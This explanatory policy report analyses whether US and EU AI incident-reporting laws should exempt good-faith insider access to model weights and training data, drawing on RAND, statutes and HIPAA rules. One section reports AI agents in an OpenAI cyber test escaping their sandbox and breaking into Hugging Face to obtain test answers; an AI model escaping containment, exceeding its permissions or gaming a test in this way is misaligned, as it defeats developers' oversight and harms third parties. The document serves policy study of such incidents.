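# Should good-faith insider access be exempt from AI security incident reporting?

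## Who has inside access, and what an exemption would cover

AI security incident reporting means notifying a public authority when the protection of an AI model fails, for instance through a theft, break-in or leak. Several US laws and bills require, or would require, developers of the most capable models to report such incidents, which can include unauthorized access to a model's weights. But most people who handle weights are the developer's own staff or outsiders it has let in to do a job. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to exempt insiders' access that is in good faith and within their assigned work, and whether the same rule should apply to training data.

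### Weights and training data

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, converts text into numbers and combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for each possible next word. Training adjusts the weights over a vast body of text until those probabilities are good.

The finished weights file holds most of what the developer has paid for. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture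 (the arrangement of its layers), but RAND's researchers thought a thief might infer it from the weights.

A developer cannot recall a copied set of weights. Its safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and the power to suspend an abusive user's account, work only on servers it controls, and whoever holds a copy can run or alter the model elsewhere. After the theft of a password the developer changes the password. Weights allow no such remedy, because the stolen file goes on working whatever happens to the original. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A thief may not even need the whole file: models still perform decently with each weight cut down to 4 bits, and for some designs RAND's researchers thought that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities. (For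 models that a developer publishes for anyone to download, the problem disappears, since guarding one copy then has no point.)

Training data are the text, images, code and human feedback from which a model learns. Developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers, as RAND notes, so much of the material was never under one company's exclusive control. Someone who stole a data set would also still have to pay to train a model on it. But some of the data are secret and valuable, such as the examples and ratings that paid workers produce to shape a model's behaviour, and some may contain personal details whose exposure would harm people outside the company.

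*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence and security institute RUSI, rates the risks of different kinds of access. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, received support from Google, and presents its ratings as indicative only. It rates access to training data as high risk for accidental exposure and for "capability reconstruction", in which a rival learns enough about how a model was made to build a similar one. It also rates permission to read weights as high risk, for accidental exposure and theft.

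### Who gets in, and how far

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had permission to use an organization's systems, premises or information, or who has knowledge of them. This includes former employees. For incident reporting, the useful part of this definition is that it covers anyone to whom the developer has given access.

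Several groups of people have inside access at an AI developer. Researchers open the weights to retrain a model or study how it works inside. Infrastructure engineers move the files between data centres and keep the model running for customers. Data contractors, often employed by outside firms, write and grade sample answers, so they see training data but seldom have a reason to see weights. Third-party evaluators test a model's abilities, safety or security. Depending on the agreement, they may only send it questions ("black-box" access) or may see everything, including weights and training data ("white-box" access). Staff of the cloud company that owns the servers may have physical or administrative access to the machines, even if they never look at a file. A developer may share its weights with few outside companies. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with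 securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models only to its partner Microsoft, and that other outsiders could only send requests to its most capable models and receive the answers.

"Access" can mean quite different things for these people:

- **Querying** a model means sending it a prompt and reading the answer, as any customer does. The weights stay where they are.
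- **Running** it inside the developer's systems means submitting one's own code, which uses the weights for an experiment and hands back the results.
- **Reading** the weights means opening the file and seeing the numbers themselves.
- **Copying** them puts a second working set somewhere else.

Hurel and colleagues also treat write access to the weights as a separate category. They consider it the riskiest kind of access because a person who can alter a model can remove its safety training without taking the weights.

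These kinds of access overlap more than they seem to. Even plain querying carries some risk of theft, since a competitor can collect answers in bulk and train an imitation on them. Anyone who can read the weights freely can copy them, so RAND's proposals against insider theft confine free access to an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Another option lets researchers run any code on the weights but caps the output at, for example, one gigabyte a month for each person. If the model were one terabyte, a researcher who used the whole quota to smuggle out the weights would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years. Fifty accounts used together would need 20 months, or only five for a compressed copy a quarter of the size, so RAND advises a wide safety margin.

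RAND also recommends that at most 100 people have the capped kind of access, 50 have direct access on the isolated network and 20 be able to make copies. These limits are not counts of the people who have access at any company. In 2024 many workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, still gave users full access to the weights.

Insiders may also include software. Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, argued in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that AI agents operating within a company now count as insiders. Good faith depends on what a person meant to do, so the concept fits such agents poorly.

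### What an incident report is for

An incident report is a notice that a developer sends to a public authority about a security or safety event. Its most obvious use is as a warning. If a stranger steals the weights of a dangerous model, the police can't look for the thief and other agencies can't prepare for misuse until they know of the theft.

Reports can also show patterns that no single company sees. Suppose three developers each dismiss a contractor for opening files outside his task. Each developer treats it as a personnel matter, but an authority with all three notices might see that the same staffing agency supplied all three contractors. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US regimes for enforcing security standards. Their paper, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, lists reporting, along with audits and inspections, as a way to check that developers meet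 their security obligations.

Under an exemption, the authority would not receive notices of harmless mistakes. It can do without them if it wants only warnings, but it would lose some useful information if it wants to find patterns or check on a company's controls.

Unlike an incident report, an internal log stays with the developer, where an auditor or authority can inspect it. RAND's five-level scheme of security measures includes both. Even at the lowest level, the developer records which account opened the weights and when, and from the second level up, nobody can edit those records. The developer reports only severe breaches, confirmed or suspected, to law enforcement and other interested parties. If a hundred people each opened the weights once per working day, the log would gain about 25,000 entries a year. An authority would learn little from receiving that many notices, but an auditor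 can search the log when something looks wrong.

Public disclosure is also distinct from reporting to an authority, because a report can stay confidential between the developer and the authority. Mitch and colleagues include public disclosure of noncompliance among the penalties in their models of AI regulation. According to Hurel and colleagues, as of May 2026 there was still no comprehensive framework for public reporting of incidents in which people misuse or exploit AI models. An exemption from reporting would thus not determine what the developer must log or what the public learns.

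### Four cases of insider access

Access is in scope when it falls within both the task and the permissions that the developer has assigned to the person. At RAND's lowest security level, a developer grants permissions by a few broad roles, such as engineering or human resources, so an engineer's login may open many files that her current task does not require. Opening one of them is out of scope even though her permissions allow it. For evaluators, a contract or memorandum sets the scope, ideally with an end date, and Hurel and colleagues list access that outlasts the agreed period as a separate risk.

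A person acts in good faith when she acts for the developer's purposes, or makes an honest mistake, and does not intend to misuse what she sees. She can still cause harm. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's updated guide includes negligence and unintentional acts as well as malice. RAND also attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no ill intent.

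Scope and good faith together give four cases, here with invented examples.

| | In good faith | In bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | *Honest work.* An engineer assigned to make a model faster loads its weights on a test server and times it. | *Abuse of trust.* A researcher assigned to study a model's weights opens them as her task requires, and passes what she learns to a competitor. |
| **Out of scope** | *Honest overreach.* An evaluator hired to test one model opens the folder of another with a similar name, notices, closes it and tells the developer. | *Trespass.* A contractor hired to grade answers borrows a colleague's login and downloads the whole collection of graded answers to sell it. |

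Honest overreach can be deliberate. If the service goes down at three in the morning and nobody else is awake, an engineer may knowingly open model weights outside her assignment to help her employer.

None of the four cases establishes whether anything left the developer's control. The engineer may be working honestly but not know that strangers can reach the test server over the internet, and they may then obtain the weights. The system may block the contractor's download, in which case nothing has left. A loss doesn't always involve a file, and the researcher who informs a competitor may never copy anything. Weights are far too large to memorise, but an engineer can remember an architecture, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can convey some of a developer's research secrets.

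If a law requires reports only of unauthorized access, it doesn't cover honest work, which is authorized on any reading of the word. An exemption for good-faith access within scope would then mostly restate the law, though it may still reassure a cautious company lawyer. The same exemption would have more effect under a law that required reports of every exposure of weights, whoever caused it, because a developer might cite it to avoid reporting the open test server. If the exemption covered "good-faith access" without mentioning scope, it would also include honest overreach.

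An exemption would make a real difference in cases of honest overreach. The evaluator had no permission to open the second folder, so the access was unauthorized in the ordinary sense, but a developer may see no point in reporting it to the authorities. Abuse of trust raises the opposite problem. The researcher had permission for the access but not for how she used it, and a law on unauthorized access may not cover her conduct if it leaves open whether abuse of a permission counts.

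Real events are harder to sort into these cases than invented ones. Booth observed that it is very difficult to tell whether someone using legitimate credentials is acting maliciously, has made a simple mistake, or is an outsider who has taken over the account. Scope should be easier to establish than motive, since it should be recorded in a work assignment, a permission setting or a contract. But the developer writes those records and also initially decides whether to file a report. After an embarrassing incident, it has a reason to conclude that the person's task was broader than the records show.

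## What AI laws and bills say about unauthorized access

The effect of an insider exemption would depend on the law that contains it. Three US states have enacted incident reporting laws for the most capable AI models, members of Congress have proposed others, and the EU has a voluntary code. All cover some kind of security failure involving a model's weights, but they differ on what else must happen before a developer has to report it.

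### The texts and their status

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of "frontier models" to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Its definitions, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, define frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The first kind of incident is unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury".

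New York began with a broader rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, became law on 19 December 2025, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. The legislature then replaced its contents through the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. The replacement was enacted on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026), another tracker. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

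Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same definition. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. As of December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three in force.

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Its sponsors included Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, when it went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new incident reporting obligations on AI developers. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the three state laws as examples of what this clause targets. On 19 November,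 Trahan released a new outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. No bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for safety rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). States may move faster, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But a Utah bill with a 15-day reporting deadline died in the state senate this year after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill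 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

A second federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), comes from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The text is dated 23 June 2026 and has no bill number yet. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the act since August 2026.

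| Text | Trigger involving weights | Harm or risk required | Deadline | Training data | Exemption for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Death or bodily injury | 15 days | Not covered | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape | Demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Not covered | None |
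| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Not covered | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Death or bodily injury | 72 hours | Not covered | None |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Same as California | None | 72 hours | Not covered | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Unauthorized access, theft, attempted theft, or evidence of exfiltration or material compromise; some near misses | None, except that a near miss must have posed a serious risk; a "credible prospect" test applies at least to attempts | 7 days | Not named, but the Secretary could add it | None |
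| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration | The breach must be serious | 5 days | Not named | None |

California, the amended New York law, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### What the harm threshold does

Suppose an engineer at a California developer copies the weights of a frontier model in March and sells them abroad. The developer finds out in April. Nobody has been hurt, so the theft is not a critical safety incident and SB 53 does not require the developer to report it to the state. If the buyer uses the model in an attack that injures someone in November, the theft becomes reportable. The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, under the law's reporting section (also available from Counsel Stack).

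The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it has killed or injured someone. A developer could believe the thief was about to use the model in an attack and still have no duty under this clause to warn anyone. The amended RAISE Act and SB 315 have the same gap because they combine the same definition and emergency rule.

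Adding an insider exemption to one of these laws would therefore remove very few reports, and those few should be kept. The definition already excludes honest work, as well as honest overreach, such as opening the wrong folder, unless someone is killed or injured. The exemption would matter only if an insider opened or moved weights in good faith but without permission, and death or injury followed, for instance because an attacker obtained a copy from a badly protected server. Authorities have a strong reason to hear about such a case, however innocent the engineer was.

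A law can exclude trivial events from reporting without waiting for an injury. The RAISE Act as passed required a report if unauthorized access provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of weapon or autonomous criminal conduct. If an employee accidentally published the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon, the developer would probably have had to report it within 72 hours, and the Act expressly listed "inadvertent release" as a trigger. If an evaluator briefly opened the wrong folder, that would hardly have been evidence of increased risk, so the developer could have left it out of its reports without an exemption and without having to establish her motives.

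This version also went further on misuse by people with permission to access the weights. Besides unauthorized access, it listed their "misappropriation" and "malicious use", so it probably would have covered a researcher who opened the weights for her job and then used them to help a rival. The amendment removed both terms. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

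Senate Bill 8828 lets the new state office that will run New York's scheme consider additional reporting requirements where they serve safety and transparency. This may restore some of the reporting lost when the legislature narrowed the definition, but because that change was so recent, it is debatable whether the office's power extends to a general duty to report harmless access.

In the EU, reporting depends on how serious an incident is. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and doesn't list theft of weights. The Code of Practice adds that signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and gives exfiltration of weights as an example. A signatory could therefore have to report stolen weights well before anyone uses them. An insider who reads weights outside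 her assignment but doesn't take them would be a harder case. The code doesn't mention access alone, so the developer would have to judge whether the breach was serious.

### The FRONTIER Act and the word "unauthorized"

The FRONTIER Act reuses California's clause on weights but drops the last few words, on death and injury, so any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident. The developer would have to report the incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred.

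Without the harm threshold, only the word "unauthorized" limits which incidents developers must report. The grammar leaves open whether it applies only to "access", but it must also apply to modification and exfiltration, because developers modify weights whenever they train a model and would otherwise have to report every training run. The bill doesn't define "unauthorized". Its ordinary meaning covers the evaluator who opens the wrong folder, and the developer would have three days to report it.

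Section 4 covers safety frameworks, audits, transparency reports, incident reports, penalties and registration. Nothing in it exempts good-faith insider access from incident reporting. The words "good faith" occur once, in a rule that protects a developer from liability for a reasonable and honest misstatement in a transparency report. The redaction provisions let a developer keep trade secrets out of published documents, but they don't release it from notifying the Under Secretary of an incident. The drafters plainly expected outsiders to see sensitive material, because they let a developer forbid its auditors to copy documents or take notes. They did not address what should happen if an auditor opens weights unrelated to the audit.

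The Under Secretary could not easily add an exemption later. The bill would let this official decide the format and procedure of reports, what else they must contain and the size of the companies covered, but it would not expressly let the official narrow the definition of an incident. The summary from Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as narrow. The agency could issue guidance on what "unauthorized" means, but a court might disagree.

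This uncertainty could be expensive, because a developer could owe up to $1 million for each violation, and each day a violation continues counts as another one. If a company treated an engineer's access as authorized and a court found 30 days later that it should have reported it, the maximum penalty would be $30 million. SB 53 caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster. A cautious developer might respond by reporting every time an employee opens the wrong folder. It might also write its access policies so broadly that they authorize almost everything its staff do, which would reduce reports but also weaken its internal controls.

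The authority could learn of such a policy from someone other than the developer, because the FRONTIER Act and the three state laws all provide a channel for the public to report incidents.

### Exceptions for tests, but not for people

The exceptions these texts make for safety testing are not insider exemptions. The fourth kind of critical safety incident in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act involves a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Evaluations are excluded because evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a developer that had to report every success would have an incentive to test less.

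The exception applies to the model's behaviour. If the evaluator running the test copies the weights without permission, the clause on weights still applies to her.

The definition of "deploy" has a similar exception for giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation, and Illinois adds research to those purposes. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report each time it sends an unfinished model to a testing firm, but the definition of an incident stays the same. The amended RAISE Act does not apply to accredited New York universities doing academic research on AI models, or to Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. This exemption covers only the university's own obligations, so it would not help a company if a visiting professor opened the wrong model weights on its premises.

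The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in the House in July 2026, follows the same pattern. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Developers would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security. The testing exclusion might apply to a person's conduct as well as a model's, but only during a test, and whether the person acted in good faith makes no difference.

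### Protecting weights from insiders, and reporting on them

The state laws address insiders more in their provisions on prevention. New York's amended RAISE Act requires a large developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". Illinois uses the same phrase. California's framework duties are identical to New York's, according to Morrison Foerster.

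This duty is broader than the duty to report because a developer must prepare for an insider's theft whether or not it would injure anyone. It is narrower in that it covers modifying and transferring the weights but doesn't mention access, so merely reading them may fall outside it. It also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the duty to report applies to anyone who trains a frontier model.

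The phrase "by internal or external parties" also helps show what "unauthorized" means. A law that refers to unauthorized transfer by internal parties assumes that an insider with a valid login can still act without authorization. If the same law then requires reports of "unauthorized access", a court would have reason to think that these words include insiders too. The FRONTIER Act, where the meaning of "unauthorized" would matter most, requires developers to secure weights against unauthorized modification or transfer but omits the phrase. The drafters may have thought it unnecessary, but its absence leaves a court with less evidence that "unauthorized" covers insiders.

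The difference between the two duties leaves the authorities with little information. If an employee moves a copy of the weights to a private server and nobody is hurt, the developer may have violated New York and Illinois law by failing to follow its own framework, but it has no incident to report. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors each year. The auditors must assess internal controls, so they might find the copy. The FRONTIER Act also provides for annual audits, but New York's law doesn't.

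### How the Supreme Court read "exceeds authorized access"

Lawyers deciding whether an insider's access was unauthorized will probably turn to *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 US Supreme Court decision. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. His department allowed such searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorization or "exceeds authorized access".

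The court ruled six to three for Van Buren. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so his corrupt purpose did not make the search a crime under this statute. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It worried that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to send a private email or read the news on a work computer against company policy.

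If a court applied this reading to the FRONTIER Act, a researcher whose task required her to open model weights would not have had unauthorized access, even if she opened them to help a competitor. Her employer might have to report if she also moved the weights out of the company, since exfiltration is a separate trigger, but perhaps not if she only studied them and passed on what she learned. The evaluator who opened the wrong folder by honest mistake would have had unauthorized access if that folder was off limits to her, so her mistake could be reportable even if it did no harm.

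The court also left open whether authorization depends only on technical barriers or also on limits in contracts and policies. If only technical barriers count, an engineer whose login opens every model has authorized access to all of them, whatever her assignment. A developer with poor access controls would then have fewer reportable incidents than one with good controls.

There are good reasons not to apply *Van Buren* to reporting laws. The court was interpreting a phrase that the hacking statute defines in detail, whereas the AI laws use "unauthorized access" without defining it. An employee could go to prison for breaking an office rule under a broad reading of the hacking statute, while a broad reading of a reporting law would require her employer to send a notice. A narrow reading of a reporting law would also defeat part of its purpose, because the authority would not hear about some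 of the most worrying insiders.

Courts might still read the phrase narrowly. They often give similar words similar meanings, and a company facing a fine of $1 million a day would argue that it could not be expected to guess what the phrase means. State courts interpreting state laws do not have to follow the Supreme Court's reading of a federal law, so the same phrase might come to mean different things in California and New York. Legislators can avoid these problems by defining the phrase.

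### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The AI Incident Reporting Act's clause on weights is the most elaborate and the least clear. It lists unauthorized access, theft and attempted theft, and describes the weights as ones that the developer "reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining". Some words seem to be missing, because weights cannot obtain anything. The drafters probably meant an attempt that had a credible prospect of obtaining the weights.

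It is unclear how much of the clause this qualifier limits. If it limits only attempted theft, developers can ignore the thousands of hopeless attacks that any large company receives but must report all unauthorized access, including honest overreach. If it limits the whole clause, they can also leave out some access that never put the weights at risk, such as an engineer opening a folder that contains only a model's documentation. Even the second reading wouldn't exempt the access of the evaluator with the wrong folder if she could have copied the weights from it, because the test concerns what a person could have obtained, regardless of intent.

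The same paragraph separately covers evidence that someone has exfiltrated or "materially compromised" the weights, even if the original access was authorized. If an engineer acting within her permissions left the weights on a server open to the internet and strangers downloaded them, the developer would have to report the loss.

The bill's clause on near misses is even more relevant to good faith. A developer must report a near miss if one of the listed incidents was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. One example the bill gives of such circumstances is the absence of "capability or intent on the part of a user".

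Suppose a faulty setting lets 500 contractors download the weights of a dangerous model, and a contractor discovers this by accident and tells the developer. Nothing is stolen, but the near-miss clause could still require a report if theft was reasonably likely and only the contractors' honesty prevented it. An exemption for good-faith access would instead remove that requirement because the contractor was honest. A brief mistake by one trusted employee might not make theft likely enough for the clause to apply, and the bill doesn't explain whether "user" includes the developer's own staff.

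Developers would have seven days to report once they knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred. The Secretary could shorten this period and would have to require faster reports where serious harm was imminent or continuing. Seven days would give a developer more time than 72 hours to find out why an employee opened a file. Under the heading "good-faith reporting", the bill would also let a developer send an incomplete first report and supplement it later. "Good faith" here refers to the developer's honesty towards the government, not the motives of the person who accessed the weights.

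Moran's bill also offers developers something in return. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit, prosecution or administrative proceeding against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. There are three exceptions:

- Agencies may use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety.
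- The Secretary may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- Anyone may still hold the developer liable on the basis of information obtained independently.

The fine for violating the act could reach $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting as a separate offence.

These protections weaken the argument that developers need an exemption to keep reports of harmless mistakes from being used against them. But the bill restricts only the use of reports against the developer, not against the insider, and a report must describe any known or suspected "threat actor". An evaluator who admitted an honest mistake could therefore be named in a government file, with less protection than the company that reported her.

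### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

A breach in July 2026 was an early test of these definitions. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its own role five days later.

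OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the breach, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. They examined the definition of an incident shared by California, New York and Illinois, although only California's law was in force at the time. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm of a kind that the breach did not cause. One of these three covers model weights, but the agents were after test answers, so the breach would have been a poor fit even without the injury requirement.

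That left the clause on deceptive models, which has three elements:

- **Deception.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But perhaps they simply used every available means to complete the task, and the public accounts did not establish whether they tried to hide it.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** This was arguably met. OpenAI had set out to test cyberattack skills in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.
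- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They found this the hardest to satisfy, because the breach caused no physical injury and limited financial loss, and was a long way from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the statute.

All three must hold at once, so doubt about any of them is a reason not to report.

The federal bills would change the case for a report to different degrees. The FRONTIER Act includes loss of control of a model without requiring harm, which makes the case much stronger, though Arnold and Llerena caution that loss of control is hard to define. The AI Incident Reporting Act expressly covers a model that tries to circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorized access to systems. It exempts behaviour elicited "solely" through a test designed for that purpose, but a break-in at an outside company is hard to fit into that exemption. Under the AI Kill Switch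 Act, OpenAI could have argued that the incident fell outside the law because it began in a structured test.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that these conditions require a developer to determine whether a model was deceptive or a risk has grown before it knows whether to report. Authorities need the reports to learn those same things. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even where no harm has occurred. A good-faith exemption would face the same objection, since the developer would have to decide what its employee intended before the authority had heard of the incident.

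### Training data

None of the US texts requires a report when someone steals training data, so an exemption for good-faith access to that data would have no effect. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, which cannot be read to include the documents or human ratings used in training. A contractor who downloaded and sold a developer's whole collection of graded answers would not trigger the weights clause in any of these texts.

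The AI Incident Reporting Act has a looser definition of weights that includes "other internal artifacts" sufficient to reproduce or run a model. Training data probably doesn't fit this phrase, because a data set is not inside the model and reproducing the model from it would take an expensive new training run. Theft of training data is more likely to be covered under the clause that lets the Secretary add further kinds of incident by regulation, provided they relate to serious harm to national security or public safety. This might include theft of data used to train a model on dangerous pathogens, but it would not include theft of ordinary web text.

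A person who secretly inserts examples into training data can change the finished model's weights and therefore how it behaves. A prosecutor or regulator could argue that this indirectly modifies the weights without authorization. The statutes don't address whether indirect modification counts. If the argument succeeded, the FRONTIER Act would cover some insiders who alter training data but none who only read or steal it. The state laws would still require death or injury.

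The EU's code does not name training data either, though a large theft might count as a serious cybersecurity breach if it involved the model closely enough. If a data set contains personal details, privacy law may instead require its exposure to be reported, and that law has its own rules for employees who open records by mistake.

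## Good-faith exemptions in other reporting systems

None of the AI laws and bills exempts insiders from incident reporting, but several older reporting laws do. The closest models are US rules on medical records, California's law on data breaches, and a federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. European privacy law and the rules for nuclear security and aviation instead have harmless events recorded, or encourage people to report them, and reduce the duty or penalty that follows.

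### Medical records opened by mistake

In the US, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and its rules limit who may see a patient's records. A hospital or insurer that discovers a breach has at most 60 days to notify the patient. It must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but it can report breaches affecting fewer than 500 people once a year.

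The definition of a breach, which eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* gives as it stood in August 2026, has three exceptions:

- A member of the workforce, or someone else acting under the organization's authority, sees or uses a record unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of that authority, and no improper use or disclosure follows.
- Someone authorized to see records accidentally discloses one to another authorized person at the same organization, and no improper use or disclosure follows.
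- Information reaches a person with no right to it, but the organization believes in good faith that this person could not have kept it. A nurse might hand a patient the wrong discharge papers and take them back before he can read them.

The workforce exception is the closest to what legislators might write for AI developers. HHS illustrated it in *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (Federal Register, 2009) with a billing employee who opens an email that a nurse sent him by mistake. The email contains a patient's details, which he has no permission to see. He notices the error, alerts the nurse and deletes the message.

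His access was unintentional because he meant to read his email, not a stranger's medical record. He acted in good faith, as his warning to the nurse shows. He also acted within the scope of his authority, though this is less obvious. He had no authority to see this record, but HHS asks whether the person was acting on the organization's behalf at the time, and opening work email is part of his job. Because he also did nothing improper with what he saw, the hospital does not have to notify anyone.

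HIPAA's "scope of authority" is therefore broader than in-scope access for AI insiders, which requires permission. The evaluator who opens the wrong model's folder, notices and tells the developer would probably qualify for the exemption under a rule worded like HIPAA's, even though she didn't have permission to open it.

Now suppose a nurse looks up a film star who is a patient on another ward. She opens the file on purpose, out of curiosity and not for the hospital, so she fails the first three conditions. She may satisfy the fourth by telling nobody, but the exception requires all four. HHS gave the similar example of a receptionist reading a friend's file, and its *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (Federal Register, 2013) repeated that the exception does not cover "snooping employees".

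The requirement that access be unintentional also excludes some people with good motives. An engineer who knowingly opens weights outside her assignment to restore a failed service would not qualify under that wording.

### What HHS refused to exempt

An event that fits none of the exceptions may still not require notice if the organization can show a low probability that someone has compromised the information. The organization must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the information is, who received it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organization has reduced the risk. If a hospital recovers a stolen laptop and a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files, the hospital may not have to send notices.

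The rule treats an event as a breach unless the organization can show that an exception applies or that the probability is low. The organization must also document its reasons so that an investigator can later check how it classified the event.

The 2009 version of this part of the rule required notice only if there was a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm to the patient. About 60 of the comments HHS received supported that standard, mostly from health providers, insurers and professional associations, and about 10 opposed it, mainly from members of Congress and consumer groups. HHS nevertheless replaced the harm standard in 2013 with a test of whether the information had been compromised. It explained, in a passage reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, that judging harm to an individual was too subjective and would lead organizations to inconsistent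 results.

HHS also rejected the opposite extreme, requiring notice of every improper use or disclosure. It thought such a rule would be very costly, and that patients who routinely received notices of trivial events might become anxious or stop paying attention.

Many commenters wanted HHS to exempt violations of the "minimum necessary" standard, which requires organizations to limit staff to the information they need for their duties. These violations are common, and involve a person with a legitimate reason to open part of a record opening too much of it. HHS refused because not all of these violations carry a low risk. Organizations must assess each one, though they may treat the fact that the information never reached an outsider as lowering the risk.

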